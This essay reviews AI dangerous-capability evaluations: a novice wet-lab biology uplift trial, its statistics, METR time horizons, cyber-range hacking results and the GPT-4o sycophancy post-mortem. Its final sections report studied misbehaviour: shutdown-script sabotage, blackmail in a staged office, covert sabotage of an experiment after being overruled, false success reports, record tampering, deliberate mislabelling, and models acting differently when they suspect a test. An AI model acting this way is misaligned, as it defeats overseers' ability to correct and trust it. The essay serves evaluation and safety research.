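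The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to a group. The model group could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off, so the trial tested the models rather than the public products.

Participants worked in an equipped laboratory with a goal for each task and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant. They had no protocol and no human help. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

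Five tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
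| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so 1 means no difference. None of the differences was statistically significant. Only nine people succeeded at the core tasks, four in the model group and five in the internet group, so two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

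Cell culture came closest to a clear benefit, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the model group succeeded, against 62.5% of the internet group (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one result at this level isn't very surprising, though it would normally count as significant. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

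Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI access would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

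The model group also got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so the 22 comparisons overlap heavily. A separate analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that models helped people progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. I think "a modest uplift, not yet established" describes these results better than "no uplift".

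### How large an effect could the trial detect?

A non-significant result means that chance alone could plausibly have produced the difference, not that the true difference is zero. The interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut success by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between. A doubling is towards the upper end of that range, so the result is some evidence against it but doesn't rule it out.

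The number of participants needed to detect a given effect depends on the two success rates, *p*₁ without models and *p*₂ with them:

*n* per group = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, which Hong and colleagues used, and 0.842 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, this gives

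6.18 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 250

The trial had 76 and 77. The same formula gives the numbers for other effects.

| True effect of models | Success rate with models | Needed per group, 80% power | Needed per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | 1,290 | 2,260 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 250 | 440 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 78 | 137 |
| 5 times | 33.0% | 25 | 44 |

These figures are approximate, and the exact test used in the trial needs somewhat more people, especially in the bottom row. Hong and colleagues similarly calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

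The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. The tasks turned out to be much harder than their pilot work had suggested, which left the trial weaker than planned.

How much this matters depends on how large an effect would be worrying. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift studies should have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. They also want researchers who claim safety to show that the effect lies within limits set in advance, instead of reporting "no significant difference".

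By that standard, the trial is quite informative, because it had enough people to detect a fivefold increase and the top of its interval is well below five. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make novices five times as likely to complete these tasks in eight weeks, but it can't rule out a smaller increase, including a doubling of the success rate.

### What the experts got wrong

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median answers. (Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate forecasts.)

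| Group | Internet only | With models | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasts for the model group were clearly too high. Four of its 77 people succeeded, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the true success rate, and all three median forecasts were above that range. But the forecasts also implied that novices would be 1.3 to 2.3 times as likely to succeed with AI as without it, and those ratios all fall within the trial's interval. The trial therefore ruled out a success rate of a quarter for novices with AI, but did not rule out that AI roughly doubles their chances. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed with or without AI.

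The forecasters didn't treat the result as proof of a false alarm. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The result is harder to reconcile with Brent and McKelvey (2025). *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey could reply that paid students working four hours a day are not very motivated. But the trial also made the work easier than it would really be, since participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and some tasks were simplified.

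### Was it the novices or the models?

A trial with newer models could turn out very differently if novices failed because the models gave bad advice, but better models might not help them much if they failed for lack of manual skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the model group's conversations and notebooks for the cloning task. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a problem a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

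But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both a workable combination and a workable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29, or 41%, succeeded. The researchers also report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make, and handled badly written prompts less well.

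If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is generous because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work, but it shows that bad advice could have hidden a substantial benefit.

SecureBio, which did the reanalysis with the research organisation RAND, also created the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has some stake in whether written tests predict laboratory performance. Its researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection and that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this, since more than half of the internet group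 managed cell culture without a teacher, but about 93% of that group failed to complete the three core tasks.

About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failing experiment. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, weren't detectably better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

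### Large effects on paper

A computer-based study published the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. Novices answered questions from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet and an expert average of 22.2%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

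Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with models, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the success rates. Average accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a ratio of about three and a half. This is still a large effect, although the study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

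The gap between this result and the laboratory trial is the best evidence that written tests overstate practical help. If a model can answer a question by itself, a novice can score well by copying the answer. Models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On LAB-Bench, for example, models alone scored 60.5%, while novices with models scored 42.2%.

Models showed no benefit on one long virology task, where people with them scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having a model. The human participants' instructions were also missing a required section, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the result suggests that how much a model helps on written tasks depends a good deal on how easily the control group can find the right source.

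Models can help experts as well as novices. In a trial described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs drew up plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable. This was also a written test, so it doesn't show how much a model would help in a laboratory.

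### What applies to the models of late 2026

The trial began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Righetti counts four frontier models launched during the trial. He proposes repeating such trials about every six months so that companies can check their quicker tests against them. This one cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, and he sees finding skilled staff as the bigger obstacle.

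Predictions for a repeat of the trial differ. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of participants with model access to complete the core tasks in 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues, who had seen newer models correct the old mistakes, think future trials could find greater uplift. Another trial of 153 people would probably detect a tripling of the success rate, but again could not reliably detect a smaller increase.

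Companies have to classify their models without that evidence. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and treats the later Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 and fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

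CB-1 concerns roughly the kind of person who took part in the laboratory trial. The classification is a judgement about risk and doesn't measure what novices achieve in the lab, so it doesn't show that the trial's result would now be different. But a trial of models from 2025 also can't show that the classification is a false alarm.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version, Fable 5.2, is the same model with strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

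Written benchmarks mattered less in the CB-2 decision than in the warnings of 2025. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR found that most of the case rested on exercises in which people worked with the model and it failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. Such exercises are closer to real use than a list of questions, but a poor result may partly reflect how people used the model.

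## When do tests miss a danger that is there?

The laboratory trial was so small that it could easily have missed a doubling of novices' success. Most misses have similarly ordinary causes. Testers may get less out of a model than a determined user would, or they may run out of time. The test may be too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities, or nobody may have thought to test for the problem.

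### Weak elicitation

A capability evaluation measures the model together with its tools, its instructions and the number of attempts it gets. Better scaffolding greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflow flaws, and company results from 2025 show differences nearly as large.

On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. METR had already got 0.51 out of Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was 0.30, ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, which may be true, but it leaves open which score is closer to what the model can do.

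A test can also miss a danger by giving the model too few attempts. Google DeepMind gave the model one attempt at each task in its only AI research test and first reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score with several attempts, it got about 0.72. Eight independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of success, would give a 73% chance of at least one success, but real attempts are less independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, so extra attempts can help only with that last third.

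The many-attempt score is a better guide to danger than the one-attempt score when the user can recognise a success. A hacker knows when an attack has worked and can throw away the failures. A novice with eight different laboratory protocols may not know which is right. In that case the one-attempt score is the better guide, because counting the best of eight would overstate the risk.

A model could also score badly on purpose if it recognises the test. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had another AI system read the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely.

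### Safety claims without the reasoning

In 2025, outside critics argued that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly didn't support the companies' claims about safety. The companies reported strong results, then said the model was below the dangerous level without saying which results would have put it above.

OpenAI's report on o3, for example, gave results for four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI said that the first was reaching saturation, meaning that scores were getting too close to the maximum to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which kept o3 just under the company's high-risk threshold. But it didn't explain how it reached that conclusion from the scores, so it's unclear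 what score would have crossed the threshold if beating experts didn't.

The verdict may still have been right, and the laboratory trial, which included o3, later gave it some support. But OpenAI couldn't have known the trial's results when it published the report, so they don't justify its reasoning.

One reply to the critics defended very high thresholds on the grounds that the tests required little long-term memory and no learning on the job, so scores probably exaggerated how useful the models were in practice. On that view, a company could reasonably call a model safe even though it outscored experts. The argument seems decent, but a company that relies on it can say so and name the result that would change its mind, which takes far less work than running better tests.

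### Too few attempts, too little access

When a model rarely succeeds at a dangerous task, a short test will often record no successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models' hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, and AISI reports that it did so in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no successes.

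More generally, if a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate still compatible with the result (at 95% confidence) is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten failures this is 26%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 300 failures. Each attempt also has a limit on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). On The Last Ones, AISI let some runs continue to 100 million tokens. Within a run, the number of completed steps can't fall as the model uses more tokens, so a lower limit can make a test miss an ability but can't make it find one the model lacks.

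Outside testers rarely have time for hundreds of attempts. METR runs each of its software tasks six times, and a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Some models get one late or not at all. At one point in 2026, METR listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models it had no estimate for.

Evaluators are less likely to miss a danger when developers give them better access. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a checklist of questions that METR put to OpenAI about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version without the usual safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) found that its result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting a task's expected answer from hidden code. It detected more cheating by Sol than by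 any public model it had tested with the same setup. Counting those runs as failures may understate the model's ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly, but counting them as successes clearly overstates it. METR also did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary.

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found a possible failure of the company's early warning, though not one that led to harm. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research faster than people could manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early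 warning threshold.

Readers can't check this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

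### Tests that models have outgrown

If a model passes nearly everything in a test, the test shows little more than the minimum the model can do. Evaluators can miss a danger if they treat the highest score the test allows as the limit of the model's ability.

METR's time horizon has run into this problem. METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In simplified form,

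chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*s*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *s* at 1, two invented models with horizons of 20 and 50 hours would do this well:

| Task length | Horizon of 20 hours | Horizon of 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 98% |
| 4 hours | 83% | 93% |
| 16 hours | 56% | 76% |
| 50 hours | 29% | 50% |

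Short tasks barely distinguish the two models. The gap reaches 20 points on 16-hour tasks, but with only a dozen tasks of that length, the standard error on each score is 12 to 14 points. A tester needs many long tasks, but having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that its set of tasks gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The interval includes both a model that completes half the tasks that take an expert one long working day and a model that completes half the tasks that take well over a working week. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, it couldn't have determined from this result whether the model had crossed it. The two ends of the interval are 2.7 doublings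 apart, or about 11 months of progress at the four-month doubling time given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Earlier estimates were just as imprecise. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low.

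The Mythos estimate may be too high or too low. METR doesn't know exactly how long its tasks take people, and noise in those times tends to inflate the horizons of the most capable models. METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting for this might lower them by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut would turn 16 hours into about 11. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day.

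In the other direction, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, argues that the true horizon is probably above 40 hours. Its evidence is that Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that Anthropic expected to take an expert more than 40 hours. But with only three tasks, a model with a 30% success rate on such tasks would complete at least two about 22% of the time. The result makes a horizon above 40 hours believable, but I wouldn't call it likely on this evidence alone.

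METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. In the second half of the title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

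Epoch AI's results are similar to METR's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that scored highest on its general index of capabilities. So a long time horizon can overstate how well a model would do work that needs judgement, even when the horizon itself is an underestimate. Hacking is different because it's usually obvious whether an attack has worked.

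### A hacking test with biases in both directions

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

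OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs it completed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the loss of the twelfth to an unrelated infrastructure problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence, so luck isn't a plausible explanation. The implications for real companies are much less clear, because some of the test's conditions suggest a higher risk to them and others a lower one.

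| Condition of the test | Effect on an estimate of real-world risk |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Overstates what users of the public model can do |
| No active defenders | Overstates success against a company that watches its network |
| Extra starting access, from a setup error | Overstates success for an attacker who starts with less |
| Hardened network, no planted way in | May understate success against weaker networks |
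| No human help | May understate what a skilled attacker could do with the model |
| One target at a time, median cost $168 | May understate the risk from cheap attacks on many targets |

The absence of defenders is probably the most important of the first three. AISI had said that its earlier ranges also lacked penalties for setting off alerts. A model that can make mistakes unnoticed for a median of 15.4 hours has a much easier task than one that a security team might remove after ten minutes. The setup error matters less for comparing models. If the Sol runs had the same extra access, the error can't explain why Sol failed and both Astra models succeeded.

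However, because each attempt costs so little, a big fall in the success rate needn't mean a big fall in the risk. Suppose that active defenders would cut the success rate to 5%. At $168 an attempt, an attacker could try 60 separate companies for about $10,000 and would have a 95% chance of getting into at least one. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker keeps access to the model throughout, though an AI company with working safeguards would hope to cut it off after the first few.

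AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the results show a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". In August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that level for Astra. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

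Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second definition, but it is a single network without defenders, so the evidence it provides is incomplete. AISI's conclusion still looks reasonable because OpenAI had separate evidence from a hardened browser and operating system. The conclusion applies only to the models without their safeguards, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out.

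Zero Energy also can't show how much further the Astra models could go, because they solved it every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a test with harder problems, run on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. Its failure on the Elite challenges suggests an upper limit for GPT-6 Astra, though better elicitation might raise it. The model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that what is hard for people is not always hard for a model.

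### A risk nobody had a test for

All the tests so far were at least designed to detect the right danger, but in July 2026 AISI came across one it wasn't measuring. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that, in a capability evaluation comparing two cyber ranges, an AI agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI learned of this because somebody examined what the agents had done. A score that recorded only whether the agent had completed its task would have left it out.

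A less dramatic miss reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version's responses were sycophantic, meaning that they were aimed too much at pleasing the user. They flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this problem got past the company's checks before release.

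The update had passed its standard tests and done well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the update. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company had been discussing the risk for some time.

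It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was misleading because people tend to like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model will probably get better ratings, at least at first. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and it thinks this helped cause the problem. The training and the test therefore shared a bias toward sycophancy, and a larger A/B test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

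OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release. It also committed to blocking a launch over testers' doubts even when the measurements look good. The second commitment would probably have stopped the April update. It would also stop some harmless updates, and the post-mortem gives no figure for how often expert testers had doubts about an update that turned out to be fine. Without that figure, it's hard to say how much weight to give a tester's sense that an update is "slightly off".

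## Do staged scenarios make models look worse or better than they are?

Staged scenarios can make models look either worse or better than they are. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes testing how a model will behave as much harder than testing what it can do. Breaking into a network proves that a model can do it, but a model that blackmails somebody in an invented office may have done so for reasons that wouldn't apply in a real one.

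### What a bad act in a staged scene can mean

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tests are built. The researchers think of a situation in which a failure would do harm and write it up as a simulated workplace, with files, colleagues and messages. A second model, the auditor, runs the simulation. The researchers read the transcripts, adjust the scenario and try again. Once a scenario produces something interesting, they run it 20 times on each model, and a grader model sorts the results.

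The grader can be wrong, as in safeguard tests. When AISI tested whether models sabotage research unprompted, it traced every non-zero sabotage rate to grading errors. But even when the grader correctly identifies a bad act, there are several possible explanations for it, and each suggests a different check.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model really tends to act this way | Change details that shouldn't matter | The behaviour persists |
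| The instructions were ambiguous | State which instruction has priority | It disappears |
| The model was playing a part the story suggested | Remove the dramatic cues | It fades |
| The testers searched until something bad happened | Write new scenes without tuning them | It is rare |
| The model thought nothing was real | Give it evidence that the people are real | It becomes less common |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

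### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade also asked the models to allow themselves to be shut down, o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in one.

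Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the prompt caused the resistance. It told models to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, without specifying which took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), the researchers changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if it left the problems unfinished, and the resistance fell to zero.

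Palisade replied with more than 100,000 runs on 13 models and agreed that behaviour depended heavily on the wording. But even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the sabotage rate was as high as 97%, depending on the model and the prompt. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when Palisade put it in the system prompt, even though developers usually put their most important rules there.

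Ambiguity therefore seems to explain the cases that the clarified prompt fixed, but not the others. None of these results shows that a model wants to survive, because a model trained hard to finish its tasks would behave the same way. The motive matters for choosing a remedy, but it matters less to someone trying to switch a model off. Real users often write ambiguous instructions, and a model that resolves the ambiguity by disabling the off switch is dangerous whatever its motive.

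### Are researchers repeating the mistakes of ape-language research?

In the 1970s, several researchers reported that apes had learned to use human sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some people took this as an invented name. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what the trainers had just signed.

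In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, a group based largely at AISI, argue that researchers studying "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of its own goals, are making similar mistakes. They think these researchers are too quick to attribute human traits to models, rely too much on striking anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. A transcript of a model plotting against its employer is vivid, like the swan story, but without a control condition it's hard to tell whether the model would have done the same in a scenario that didn't encourage it.

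The best reply is that the ape researchers were making a claim about apes' minds, which evidence of copying refuted, while safety testers mostly want to know what a system will do. If an agent deletes a financial record, the record is gone whether the agent was scheming or imitating a story about scheming. This answers the complaint about human traits better than the complaint about controls. A model that is only imitating needs something to imitate, which an ordinary office may not provide, so testers still have to find out which cues the behaviour depends on.

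### Scenes built to find failures

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study is the best-known example of a staged scenario with strong cues. A model handling email at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The Jerusalem Post later reported misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios, but the figure refers to repeated runs of one scenario. The researchers had designed that scenario to leave the model few harmless ways of achieving its goals. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

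Lynch and colleagues' follow-up reports four new kinds of failure. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro is working on a fictional research project and has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead has overruled it and said the decision is final. The model secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the run the researchers describe in detail, it replaced the data with zeros, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly.

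With 20 runs, the 95% interval for that rate is roughly 34% to 74%. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. Many of them interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs.

Ambiguous instructions can't explain much of this, because the lead had been clear. The search for failures may explain some of it. The researchers developed the scene largely by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they were likely to end up with a version in which one of them failed. But Opus 4.5 never sabotaged the experiment covertly, so tuning a scene against a model doesn't guarantee a bad result. Running the scene 20 times reduces the risk of relying on one unusual transcript, but it doesn't show how often a real laboratory would present a model with this situation.

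In another scenario, a startup founder asks an agent to help him hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In another run, GPT-5.5 leaked the founder's information to a lawyer and warned the investors, even though he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count that as a failure too, because the model could be wrong about its user's guilt and should have refused instead. The tampering rate doesn't include this kind of failure, so a model could score well while informing on its users.

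The third study comes closest to the controlled experiment that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. Models had to label 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers wrote in the prompt that Anthropic (or whichever company made the model doing the labelling) would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When they reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage the refusals, the error rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence is the only plausible cause of the difference.

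A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, largely because the model then gave no usable label in about three-quarters of attempts. Most of these failures to label were deliberate refusals, which Anthropic's rules permit. As in the shutdown dispute, clearer instructions removed most but not all of the bad behaviour. GPT-5.5's error rate under the original prompt was only 11.1%, but the transcripts concerned AI welfare and surveillance, on which Claude models often take a moral stand. Transcripts chosen to elicit errors from GPT-5.5 might have reversed the ranking.

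Some worrying cases now come from outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. They cite no similar real case for their fourth case study, in which models coach people to disclose confidential information.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. If a model suspects a test in a share *a* of runs, the measured rate of bad behaviour is

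measured rate = *a* × rate when suspicious + (1 − *a*) × rate when not suspicious

Two invented models show the problem. Assume for now that neither ever suspects a test in real use.

| | Suspects a test | Misbehaves when suspicious | Misbehaves otherwise | Measured rate | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% of runs | 0% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% of runs | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

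The score is the same for both, but for Model A it is a serious miss and for Model B a false alarm.

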